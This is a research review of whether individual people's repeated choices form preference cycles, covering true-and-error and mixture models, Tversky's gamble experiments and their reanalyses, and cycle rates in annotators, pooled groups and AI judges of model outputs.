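Data pooled across people can't settle whether one person's repeated choices are independent. Birnbaum reports that when 327 people judged the same pair of gambles twice, 71 reversed their choice, while about 146 reversals would be expected if the choices were independent. But there would also be fewer reversals than expected if people simply had different stable preferences.

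The disagreement matters because the two models can classify the same behaviour in opposite ways. If the adviser draws a new ranking for each choice, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each, and all her choices are independent. Someone who always has that cyclic preference but makes errors a third of the time would behave identically. The mixture analysis would classify both people as transitive and the true-and-error analysis both as cyclic, however many choices we collected.

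According to Birnbaum, simulations show that the true-and-error test of transitivity still works when preferances change within a session. But it can't tell these two people apart, because their choices have exactly the same probabilities. We would need information other than the choices themselves, such as the adviser's teaching timetable.

### When errors explain too much

Regenwetter and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute variation to error if people are highly consistent. But participants often choose each item in a pair about half the time, and Regenwetter and colleagues find a theory unsatisfying if it allows error rates close to 50%. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), for example, could explain cycles as errors in transitive choices only if some error rates were above 25%.

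Repeating each pair within a session answers part of this objection. Suppose an annotator sees a pair twice in each of ten sessions and picks A in 10 of the 20 choices. A model that assumes one fixed preference would estimate an error rate of 50%. The true-and-error model instead bases its estimate on how often the two answers within a session differ. If they agree in every session, it estimates that the error rate is zero and that the annotator preferred A in half the sessions. If they agree in only five sessions, it estimates an error rate of 50%.

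Birnbaum has the opposite concern, that a mixture model without errors is too easy to reject. In one of his examples, people choose between two gambles with even odds, the first paying $95 or $12 and the second $84 or $10. Nobody should prefer the second, but some people will pick it by mistake. If 10% of choices go to the second gamble, enough data will reject any errorless mixture of sensible preferences. The true-and-error model would attribute all of those choices to error if 18% of choices reversed when the pair was repeated.

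The objection about high error rates still applies when an annotator reverses nearly half their repeated choices. Someone who errs a third of the time reverses 44% of them, and at that rate a cyclic preference can look exactly like the adviser's changing rankings. Before interpreting a cycle among such pairs, a researcher should offer the annotator a tie option or ask for the reasons behind each choice.

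## What experiments on individuals have found

In most of these experiments, nearly everyone chose transitively most of the time. A few people repeated the same cycle too often for slips to be a likely explanation. Estimates of their share range from about one in 18 participants to one in three.

### Tversky's experiment and its reanalyses

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles, shown as wheels. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rises by 1/24 and the prize falls slightly. In a later replication, with prizes in 2007 dollars, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone who overlooks a difference of 1/24 will take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles. The first and last gambles differ by 4/24, so the same person may notice the difference and take the better chance. These choices would form a cycle, and the person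 would be following a lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. Several had majority choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST), and Tversky concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

When Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in a 20-year period and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still reported Tversky's violations of transitivity, or of rational choice models in general, as established.

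In 2005 Myung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their Bayesian method. Tversky's explanation did better than the other models they compared. But Iverson and Falmagne had asked whether the data were clearly incompatible with WST, while Myung and colleagues asked which of several models predicted the data best. Weak data can fail to rule out WST and still favour a cyclic explanation when models are compared, as the 60% majorities did in the earlier comparison of tests.

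Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the mixture model of changing transitive rankings. Six of the eight people's choices violated at least one of the model's 20 triangle inequalities.

| Respondent | Triangle inequalities violated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | Perfect fit |

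Only respondent 3 violated the model significantly, although respondent 6 was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that one violation could be a false alarm, especially if the ten people Tversky screened out would have satisfied the model. If we also count respondent 6 as a violation at the 5% level, the probability of getting at least two violations by chance is about 6% among the eight people tested and 23% among all 18.

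Eight seems the right number of people to count when asking whether anyone has cyclic preferences. The screening was a separate task, so it would not by itself make false alarms more common in the main experiment. But it does mean we can't use these eight people to estimate how common cyclic preferences are. One clear result and one borderline result are weak support for a conclusion that so many later papers relied on.

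### A replication without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment with 18 students, without screening anyone. They added two new sets of gambles to Tversky's. In one, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder. In the other, the prizes were gift certificates for purchases such as sandwiches, coffees or movie rentals.

With Tversky's gambles, four of the 18 people had choice proportions outside the range that the mixture model allows, and one of them, respondent 16, violated the model significantly. With the equal-value gambles, eight people were outside the range, and again only respondent 16's violation was significant. Nobody violated the model significantly with the gift certificates. Across the two sets of cash gambles, 24 of the 36 data sets fitted the model perfectly, compared with none of the 1,000 data sets simulated for the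 power estimate of 76.6%.

Regenwetter and colleagues point out that two significant results in 54 tests are fewer than would be expected by chance at the 5% level. But both came from Respondent 16, and both had p-values below 0.01. If the tests were independent and all 18 people fitted the mixture model, the chance that anyone would fall below 0.01 in both cash sets would be about 0.2%. Respondent 16 therefore probably violates the model. This does not establish a cyclic preference, because unequal error rates can also cause a violation.

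The number of cycles was a poor guide to how well the model fitted. Over 20 passes through the pairs, respondent 16 produced 29 cycles with one cash set and 46 with the other. Twelve other sets of choices contained more than 29 cycles without a significant violation, and six of those fitted perfectly. One participant had 55 cycles and still fitted well. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would average 50 cycles in 20 passes but would fit the mixture model exactly, because drawing every ranking equally often gives the same choice probabilities.

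Two other studies collected many choices from each individual without selecting individuals for showing cycles. In the reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues, none of the five people studied by Tsai and Böckenholt (2006) significantly violated the mixture model, but four of the 12 gray jays studied by Waite (2001) did.

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used the same gambles as the replication and, according to Birnbaum, also concluded that almost all participants were transitive. Davis-Stober and others (2019) tested people sober and under the influence of alcohol, and let them declare ties. A lexicographic semiorder best described about half the participants, and a ranking that allows ties best described the other half. The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to, because a lexicographic semiorder does not always produce cycles. Birnbaum objects that both analyses use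 only choice proportions.

### Which decision rule fits

Ranyard and colleagues (2020) tried to explain choices between gambles like Tversky's with a model in which people compare prize with prize and probability with probability, then combine the two differences. Birnbaum reports that they fitted the model to choice proportions from 129 participants in seven published studies. It fit acceptably for about 85% of the participants, and about 30% appeared to violate WST in a way the model could explain. People whose rankings change can also violate WST, so the 30% is not an estimate of how many people had cyclic preferences.

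Birnbaum and his co-authors tested a prediction that this model shares with the lexicographic semiorder, which is that people ignore anything the two gambles have in common. Consider these two choices:

| Chance of the larger prize | Gamble R | Gamble S |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $95, otherwise $5 | $55, otherwise $20 |
| 10% | $95, otherwise $5 | $55, otherwise $20 |

The prizes are the same in both rows, and within each row both gambles have the same chance of the larger prize. Someone who ignores shared features should therefore choose R both times or S both times. But R is worth more on average in the first row ($90.50 against $53.25) and S is worth more in the second ($23.50 against $14), so people who take the probability into account may well switch from R to S.

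Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested transitivity and this prediction in 1,405 people, and Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested them in another 136. They found very few people with systematic cycles, and those people strongly violated the prediction. Neither the lexicographic semiorder nor the model of Ranyard and colleagues can explain their cycles, so Birnbaum concludes that another explanation is needed.

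### Gambles where the likely winner goes round in a circle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) started from a different rule, which is to choose the gamble more likely to pay the higher amount. One of their 11 triples had these prizes in pounds, with each of a gamble's three amounts equally likely:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who follows the rule will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

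In Butler and Pogrebna's (2018) experiment, 100 people judged every pair twice. Their choices formed some cycles in the predicted direction but more in the opposite one. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to separate errors from preferences. He estimated that, on average across the 11 triples, about 11% of people had the predicted cyclic preference and 18% had the opposite one.

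The number of triples with good evidence of cycles depends on the criterion. The reanalysis reports convincing evidence in three, where 26, 12 and 17 people made the opposite cycle both times. Its likelihood-ratio tests reject transitivity in eight of the 11 triples at the 1% level. Birnbaum's later manuscript on the 30-session experiment reports four triples with significant estimates.

The 11% figure is less reliable than the 18% figure. For the triple shown above, the model estimates that 37% of people had the predicted cyclic preference. At the estimated error rates, about 13 of them should have produced that cycle both times, but nobody did. The model fitted this triple badly, and the 37% estimate has a confidence interval of 0% to 52%.

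The opposite cycle has better support in the same triple. Fifty-nine people produced it in the first round and 39 in the second, with 26 doing so in both. Between the two rounds, participants had to rank the three gambles, which may have led some to choose more consistently afterwards.

Birnbaum rejects the idea that people making these choices generally pick the gamble more likely to win. He finds the opposite cycle more consistent with regret theory, which gives disproportionate weight to large differences between possible prizes. A person may then care more about missing a big prize than about which gamble usually wins.

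### Thirty sessions with the same people

The 100 participants answered each question only twice, so their data can't show whether a few people always have cyclic preferences or many people sometimes do. For his 30-session experiment, Birnbaum therefore chose the four triples that had produced the most cycles. He analysed the choices of 22 people.

For 20 of the 22 people, the most common pattern of preference was a ranking. But seven people showed significant evidence, at the 1% level, of a cyclic preference at least part of the time. If nobody had cyclic preferences, we would expect about 0.2 false positives among 22 people. Across everyone, about 14% of preferences were cyclic, 9% in the direction Butler and Pogrebna had predicted and 5% in the other.

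Three of the seven people had very different histories:

- Participant 12 had the predicted cyclic preference an estimated 95% of the time, and was the only person whose choices fitted the likelier-winner rule in all four triples.
- Participant 17 made the predicted cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the triples. In the other two, the same person followed the ranking Z, X, Y on 113 of 120 occasions.
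- Participant 20 most often preferred gambles with a smaller spread of prizes for the first 21 sessions, then made the predicted cycle in every triple throughout the last eight.

Slips are a poor explanation for any of these cycles, because a person who makes the same cycle more than 90% of the time is choosing very consistently. Participant 17 was just as consistent in following a ranking elsewhere. The true-and-error model fit badly for three of the 22 people, including participant 20, but it is hard to attribute eight sessions in a row with the same cycle to that misfit.

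Participant 20 also shows how choice proportions can hide a cycle. In one triple, this person chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time and Z over X 33% of the time. The majorities give the ranking Y, X, Z, and the three proportions add up to 1.78, which satisfies the triangle inequality. From the proportions alone, this person would appear transitive. Three of the seven people with significant cycles satisfied the triangle inequality exactly.

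Preferences often changed during the experiment. Birnbaum reports evidence of such changes in 14 people, and only four people fitted a single, unchanging preference pattern on all his tests.

The results also differed greatly from Butler and Pogrebna's, even though the triples were the same apart from the currency. In their data, the cycle opposite to the predicted one accounted for an estimated 33% of preferences in these four triples, compared with 5% in Birnbaum's. For the triple shown above, the estimates were 51% and 2%. Birnbaum's participants came from a different population and answered far more questions. In his study, one draw of a coloured marble also determined the prize in both gambles, so people could compare the prizes colour by colour. Birnbaum suggests that his design may have led some participants, perhaps including the cyclic ones, to develop a strategy.

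### Gambles fitted to each person

Using the same gambles for everyone may miss people whose decision rule would produce cycles only with other prizes. To avoid this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured how each of 54 students valued money and then designed gambles for that student.

They started with an amount x₀ and found the amount x₁ that made the student indifferent between a gamble with a 1/3 chance of x₁ (otherwise 11) and one with a 1/3 chance of x₀ (otherwise 16). They repeated the procedure from x₁ to find x₂, and so on up to x₅. The steps between successive amounts were then equally valuable to that student, even if they differed in money.

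One of the 14 triples they built from these amounts looked like this, with each column equally likely:

| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

Gamble A is two steps better than B in the first column and one step worse in each of the others. B compares with C in the same way, and C with A, but the two-step advantage is in a different column each time. A student who gives a two-step difference more than twice the weight of a one-step difference will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Regret theory predicts this cycle. If the student weighs differences in proportion to their size, all three gambles are equally good.

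Baillon and colleagues asked students to confirm every choice, which should have reduced slips. They found few cycles and could not reject the hypothesis that random error had caused them. Prospect theory, which is transitive, predicted the choices significantly better than the theories that allow cycles.

This is strong evidence against one explanation of cycles, because the design should detect even a small extra weight on large differences. It is weaker evidence against cycles in general, because someone whose cycles came from another rule might have shown none with these gambles. Baillon and colleagues suspect that the theories they tested did badly because those theories assume that the value of a prize does not depend on the other prizes in the same gamble.

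### Using response times

Choice probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish the adviser, whose ranking keeps changing, from someone with a cyclic preference who often makes errors. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) propose telling such people apart by how quickly they choose, since it is well established that people decide faster when one option is clearly better.

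Their method works on one pair at a time. For each time limit, we count how often the person chose A and how often they chose B within that limit. If A's count is at least as high as B's at every limit and higher at one or more, we conclude that the person prefers A. Suppose someone chose A 14 times out of 20, but their three fastest choices were all B. B is ahead at the shortest limits, so we can't draw a conclusion with this method.

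A majority is not enough because it can consist of many weak leanings towards A and a few strong ones towards B. Let V be the strength of the person's leaning at a given moment, positive for A and negative for B. The method defines the person's preference by the average of V, which is

E(V) = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

Stronger leanings produce faster choices. If A is never behind B at any time limit, then for every strength s, leanings of at least s towards A must be at least as common as leanings of at least s towards B. The expression in brackets is then never negative, so the average can't favour B. This holds whatever the distribution of the random variation in V, as long as V's average is the underlying preference.

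If the method finds a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the result a revealed transitivity violation. Every such result also violates WST, because the longest time limit includes all the choices, but not every WST violation is a revealed transitivity violation.

The adviser would not produce such a cycle if she chooses faster when the difference in distance is larger. She picks the library over the alumni center only on Wednesdays, when the library is the nearest of the three places and the alumni center is the farthest. Those should be her fastest choices for that pair, so the alumni center would fall behind at short time limits. More generally, her leads for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero on any given day, so their averages also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

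But if the adviser took equally long over every choice, each two-to-one majority would hold at every time limit, and the method would wrongly report a cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say their approach settles the debate, but this is true only if speed is a good measure of strength of preference for the people and items being studied.

Researchers applied the method to two existing datasets of repeated choices between gambles. Before the formal analysis, they did a rough check in which they classified a decision as fast if its average response time was below the participant's median. The table shows averages per participant.

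| | Davis-Stober and others (2015) | Kalenscher and others (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles | 95 | 306 |
| Cycles that violated WST | 19.53 (20.6%) | 47.19 (15.4%) |
| Violations with only fast choices | 10.62 | 42.59 |
| *As a share of WST violations* | 54.4% | 90.3% |
| *As a share of possible cycles* | 11.2% | 13.9% |

If speed were unrelated to cycles and half of all decisions were fast, about one in eight three-choice cycles would contain no slow choices. The observed shares are much higher, which suggests that near-indifference did not cause most of these violations. However, this rough check cannot rule out quick guessing, and its percentages do not estimate how many cycles were genuine. The paper concludes from its formal analysis that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect cyclic preferences.

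In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize. This is the reverse of the cycle Tversky designed his gambles to produce. A lexicographic semiorder could still explain it if people compared prizes first and ignored small differences between them.

### When a cycle may be reasonable

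Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) looked for cycles when participants had to judge unfamiliar attributes or lacked some of the information. The paper is subtitled "a rational analysis of intransitive choice and context-sensitive preference". A preference is context-sensitive if it depends on what else is on offer.

A simple case with missing information shows how a cycle could be reasonable. Suppose a travel site gives two ratings for each of three hotels:

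| Hotel | Food | Location | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Not rated | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | Not rated |
| C | Not rated | 6 | 8 |

A traveller who sees only hotels A and B can compare them directly on food, and chooses A. B and C can be compared on location, where B is better, and C and A on cleanliness, where C is better. The three choices form a cycle, but each is sensible given the information about that pair. Someone who saw all three hotels together would have no reason to prefer any of them. The traveller would also be hard to exploit with a money pump, because after three comparisons they have seen all the ratings.

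In the first experiment, five of 22 participants significantly violated the triangle inequality. According to Birnbaum, Müller-Trede later reanalysed the data with the true-and-error model, and the same five had significant estimates of the predicted cyclic preference. This is some of the best evidence for individual cycles because it does not depend on which side of the dispute about errors is right.

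Butler and Blavatskyy (2020) defend another kind of cycle. According to Birnbaum's summary, they argue that when stakes are very high, it is reasonable to choose the option more likely to bring the larger prize, even if the resulting choices are intransitive.

### Why the results differ

Four experiments report how many individuals had significant results:

| Experiment | People | Items | Model | Significant |
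|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky, reanalysed by Regenwetter and colleagues | 8, screened from 18 | Gambles designed to produce cycles | Mixture | 1 |
| Replication by Regenwetter and colleagues | 18, unscreened | Tversky's gambles and two new sets | Mixture | 1 |
| Birnbaum, 30 sessions | 22, after excluding two | Four triples with the most cycles in earlier data | True-and-error | 7 |
| Müller-Trede and others, first experiment | 22 | Options designed to produce context effects | Both | 5 |

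The samples are small, so even a difference as large as that between one person in 18 and seven in 22 has a p-value of about 0.05 by Fisher's exact test. The test also doesn't account for anything else that varied between the experiments.

Part of the gap comes from the error model. Three of Birnbaum's seven people satisfied the triangle inequality exactly, so a test of the mixture model could have flagged at most four in 22, which is much closer to the replication's one in 18. The choice of model mattered less in the experiment by Müller-Trede and others, where both analyses identified the same five people.

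Items designed to induce cycles do not reliably produce them. Baillon and colleagues adjusted their items to each person and found few cycles. Birnbaum used the same prizes as Butler and Pogrebna but obtained far fewer cycles in one direction than they had. A researcher has to guess which rule people will use, and how the choices are presented may change that rule.

Choosing the people or items most likely to produce cycles makes cycles easier to find, but the results give little evidence of how common cycles are. Birnbaum's figure of seven in 22 applies to four triples chosen because they had produced the most cycles out of 11, and all 11 had been designed to produce cycles. None of the four experiments in the table used a random sample of everyday choices, so we can't use their results to estimate how often an annotator would produce cycles in ordinary work.

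## Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

Most measurements of cycles in judgments of AI responses come from AI models acting as judges. There is a theorem about when cycles should appear in the preferences of groups of people, but there seem to be no published cycle rates for individuals. Papers often use "intransitive preferences" for all three cases, although cycles in the choices of a group or an AI judge are weak evidence about any one person.

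### Individual people

No published study seems to have had one person compare all three pairs in sets of three AI responses and reported how often the choices formed a cycle, although there may be one that uses different terms. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also mentions the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

Some existing data might help fill the gap. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), groups of three crowd workers judged 30 random pairs of AI responses to a single instruction. We would expect 30 random pairs to complete about 34 triads if there were ten responses to the instruction, and about ten triads if there were 15. Anyone with the individual choices could therefore count each worker's cycles. But unless the workers also judged some pairs twice, the count would not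 separate cyclic preferences from slips.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes a score for this kind of data, the share of an annotator's triads that are transitive, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means no violations, and 0 means as many as random choices would be expected to produce. The paper recommends allowing ties because this lowers the share of random triads that count as transitive from 75% to 48%. It tests the score only on three invented annotators, and it warns that the score is less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, which is often what reward-model annotators judge.

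We can at least estimate how many cycles slips might produce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who rejudged the same pairs of AI responses after three days did not favour the same one in 32% of cases. If slips caused all of these changes and were equally likely on every pair, the error rate would be 20%, and an annotator with a settled ranking would produce a cycle in 16% of triads. The real figure is probably lower, since some people may have changed their minds and errors tend to fall on close pairs. Still, finding cycles in 10% or 15% of triads would not by itself show that anyone had a cyclic preference.

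The same calculation gives 9% for Birnbaum's gambles, where participants reversed 18.1% of their choices between sessions. The two experiments differed in their participants and in the time between judgments, but the comparison suggests that slips may be a bigger problem with AI responses. If so, replications within a session matter even more for AI responses than for gambles.

In the unscreened gamble experiments, the share of people with significant cycles ranged from one in 18 to seven in 22, but these rates should not be applied to annotators. The gambles had a few numerical attributes, and researchers often chose the values so that a particular decision rule would produce a cycle. AI responses differ in many ways at once, and nobody controls the size of those differences. Cycles could be more common among annotators because they can switch between more attributes, or rarer because an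 annotator who sees each prompt only once has less chance to settle into a fixed rule than someone who makes hundreds of choices among the same few gambles.

### Groups of people

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about cycles in pooled preferences. The first concerns when a reward model can represent a group's preferences, which requires only that it give the higher score to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. If no pair is tied, such a model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

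One score per response cannot reproduce a cycle, as the first section showed. If there is no cycle, the majorities rank the responses, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will reproduce those majorities. This is a weak requirement, since the scores need to predict only which response wins, not by how much.

The second result is that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. It depends on these assumptions:

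- Every person has a strict ranking of all the responses.
- There are at least three people, and they draw their rankings independently.
- Either all rankings are equally likely, or people draw them from the Luce model. In the Luce model, each response has a weight, and a person picks their first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then their second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

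For n responses, Liu and colleagues show that the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n.

To see why, we can assume that there are three people and that all rankings are equally likely. For three responses, the majorities form a cycle only if the three people hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example, or the three opposite ones. This happens in 12 of 216 cases, or one in 18. If we divide a larger set of responses into separate groups of three, each group has an independent one in 18 chance of a cycle. With 30 responses there are ten groups, and the probability that at least one has a cycle is about 44%. With 300 responses it is about 99.7%. The true probabilities of a cycle are higher, because this calculation ignores triads that mix responses from different groups.

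However, 300 responses form about 4.5 million triads, and a single cycle among them rules out a perfect reward model. The theorem therefore does not show how much a reward model loses, and the model might still predict the majority preference correctly for almost every pair.

The Luce version also depends on the number of people. If A and B have weights a and b, a randomly chosen person ranks A above B with probability a/(a + b). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights all differ, a Bradley–Terry reward model can therefore represent the population perfectly, and cycles appear only because we asked a limited number of people. For example, if three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the majorities of three annotators form a cycle 2.5% of the time. With 101 annotators, this falls below 0.1%.

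So the Luce version gives a good reason to expect majority cycles in a small panel, but a weaker one in a large population. Cycles could persist in a large population if it contained groups with conflicting rankings, like Condorcet's three voters. When Liu and colleagues randomly chose the shares of people holding each of the six rankings of three responses, about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. Real shares are not random, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate for real annotators.

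None of this is evidence about individuals, because the first assumption rules out individual cycles. Even if one annotator's choices form a cycle, the majority choices may not. For example, if two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and a third chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the majority choices still give the ranking A, B, C.

### What papers on cyclic preference models cite

Several research groups have built preference models that can represent cycles, but their evidence for cycles in human preferences is often indirect. A later section describes these models.

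Huang and colleagues state that human preferences often show cyclic patterns. They cite Tversky's 1969 experiment and Gehrlein's 2006 book on Condorcet's paradox, without distinguishing cycles in one person's choices from cycles that appear when many people's choices are pooled. They also cite an article on dice that beat one another in a circle and an earlier paper on training language models without a reward model. Tversky studied individuals, but they chose between gambles rather than AI outputs, and researchers still dispute the results.

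Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, point out that a reward model cannot represent a cycle and that preferences may vary between annotators. This is a reasonable argument for expecting cycles in pooled choices, but their introduction cites no measured cycle in a group or a person.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its model on cycles constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The paper selects sets of three responses where A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. Anyone who judged only honesty would rank these responses C, A, B, so the cycle exists only because the paper compares B and C on helpfulness instead. Its four datasets of this kind contain between 216 and 363 examples each. These datasets can show whether a model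 can learn cycles, but not whether annotators produce any.

These papers therefore make it plausible that cycles could arise when developers pool many annotators' choices, but they contain no evidence that a single annotator's choices between AI responses form cycles.

### AI models as judges

AI judges are easier to study, because a researcher can ask a model about every pair in thousands of triads. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The responses came from four sets of three language models, and each set provided one triad of responses per instruction. The judge compared each pair twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities it assigned to each response.

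The judge outputs these probabilities directly, whereas we need many repeated choices to estimate a human annotator's. Three averages above one half that form a cycle therefore violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST), though the probabilities can vary slightly between calls.

| Models that wrote the responses | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles | GPT-4-Turbo: all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo: all violations |
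|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| All close | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

In the columns headed "all violations", a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and any result that does not fit a ranking with ties counts as a violation, including Luce's intransitive indifference. Of the 27 possible results for a triad, 14 are violations, but only two are cycles. When all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo had 68 violations under this definition and 23 cycles without the tie range, so at least 45 of the violations were not cycles. Xu and colleagues use the violation counts as their main results, which makes cycles seem more common than they were.

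GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles in 805 triads when the responses came from models of similar quality, compared with two when the models were far apart. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in transitivity violations when they extended the comparison to 20 models. In its review of earlier work, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that other researchers have also found non-transitivity to be more common among items of similar quality, and that it tends to be worse for weaker judges.

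GPT-3.5-Turbo is a partial exception, with many more violations than GPT-4-Turbo but fewer cycles when the models were all close. Its choices depended mostly on which response came first, so averaging the two orders left many probabilities near one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as favoring longer responses, which would produce a ranking. A judge can therefore have few cycles and still judge poorly, as a human annotator would by always picking the longer response.

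When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, the results among the 20 models contained no cycles. A cycle appeared when they used a single call per comparison, with the responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle comes from results pooled across instructions, so it need not appear in the judgments of responses to any single instruction.

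### What remains after averaging both orders

Position bias alone can create cycles. Suppose a judge always picks whichever response comes first. If it sees the pairs as A and B, B and C, and C and A, it will produce a cycle. If we present the last pair as A and C, it will produce a ranking. If we randomize the order within each pair, a quarter of triads will be circular. If we show each pair in both orders and average the choices, every pair will be a tie.

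Real judges can have a strong bias of this kind. In Xu and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the outputs changed GPT-4-Turbo's preference in 40% of comparisons when the models were all close. Averaging both orders, instead of using one order at random, reduced its violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction when the models were all close. The table shows the rates after this averaging.

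Xu and colleagues looked separately at triads where swapping the order did not change any of the three preferences. When the models were all close, one of the 217 such triads contained a cycle (0.5%), compared with 22 of the other 588 (3.7%). Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is therefore not the only cause of cycles, and that the judge may compare similar responses in a way that resembles rock-paper-scissors. One cycle is weak evidence for this. But the low rate among the 217 triads does not prove that position bias caused the other 22 cycles, because a judge is also less likely to change its preference when one response is clearly better, and such pairs rarely produce cycles.

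Changing the prompt did not reduce the number of cycles. Adding a checklist of points to consider left it at 23. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning first made its choices less sensitive to the order in which the outputs were shown, but the number of cycles rose to 47.

The share of triads with a violation also depends on how we combine the two orders. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judged responses from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The next table shows this share when the judge gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

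| Judge | Combining the likelier verdict from each order | Averaging the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 2.3% |

If a judge is 90% sure of A in one order and 60% sure of B in the reverse order, combining the verdicts gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A a 65% chance. Since the paper's definition counts some patterns with ties as violations, keeping only the verdicts makes the judge look much less consistent. With written reasoning, violation rates were slightly higher for both judges and both methods.

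All four of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to current models. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also reports that cycle rates varied substantially between AI judges of machine-written summaries, and between the qualities they were judging. Judges with fewer cycles tended to have higher reliability in the paper's statistical model (a correlation of 0.90). This would make sense if many of the cycles came from noisy judgments.

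Cycle rates from different papers are often not comparable because they are defined differently. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses both the share of triads that are circular, averaged over documents, and the share of documents with at least one cycle. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) defines its cycle rate as the share of sets that contain any cycle. Ten responses form 120 triads, so a judge with 5% circular triads would average six circular triads per set. Almost every set could then contain a cycle, and the same judge could have a rate of 5% when triads are counted and nearly 100% when sets are counted.

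### Does one AI judge have several rankings?

An AI judge's cycles could also come from a mixture of rankings, as the adviser's did. Chawla and colleagues tested this idea with seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the prompt and the order fixed, every model significantly violated strong stochastic transitivity (SST) on every set.

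A judge with one ranking can violate SST if some pairs are harder to compare than others, so Chawla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain these choices. They do give one example of a cycle. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But we cannot tell from the test results how common such cycles were.

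A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. However, the SST violations were also significant in the eight combinations of model and item set (out of 28) where the fitted mixture gave essentially all its weight to one ranking. A mixture of rankings may therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it. None of the four item sets consisted of AI responses, so we don't know whether the same mixtures appear when these models judge AI responses.

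## Building a ranking from choices that contain cycles

No ranking can agree with every choice in a cycle, but many projects need a ranking anyway. Several methods produce one, but their results sometimes differ. The table compares four of them using the annotator who ranked six items from A to F and followed that ranking in every choice but one, picking F over A. The first two methods produce only an order. The Bradley–Terry model and HodgeRank, a least-squares method, also give each item a score.

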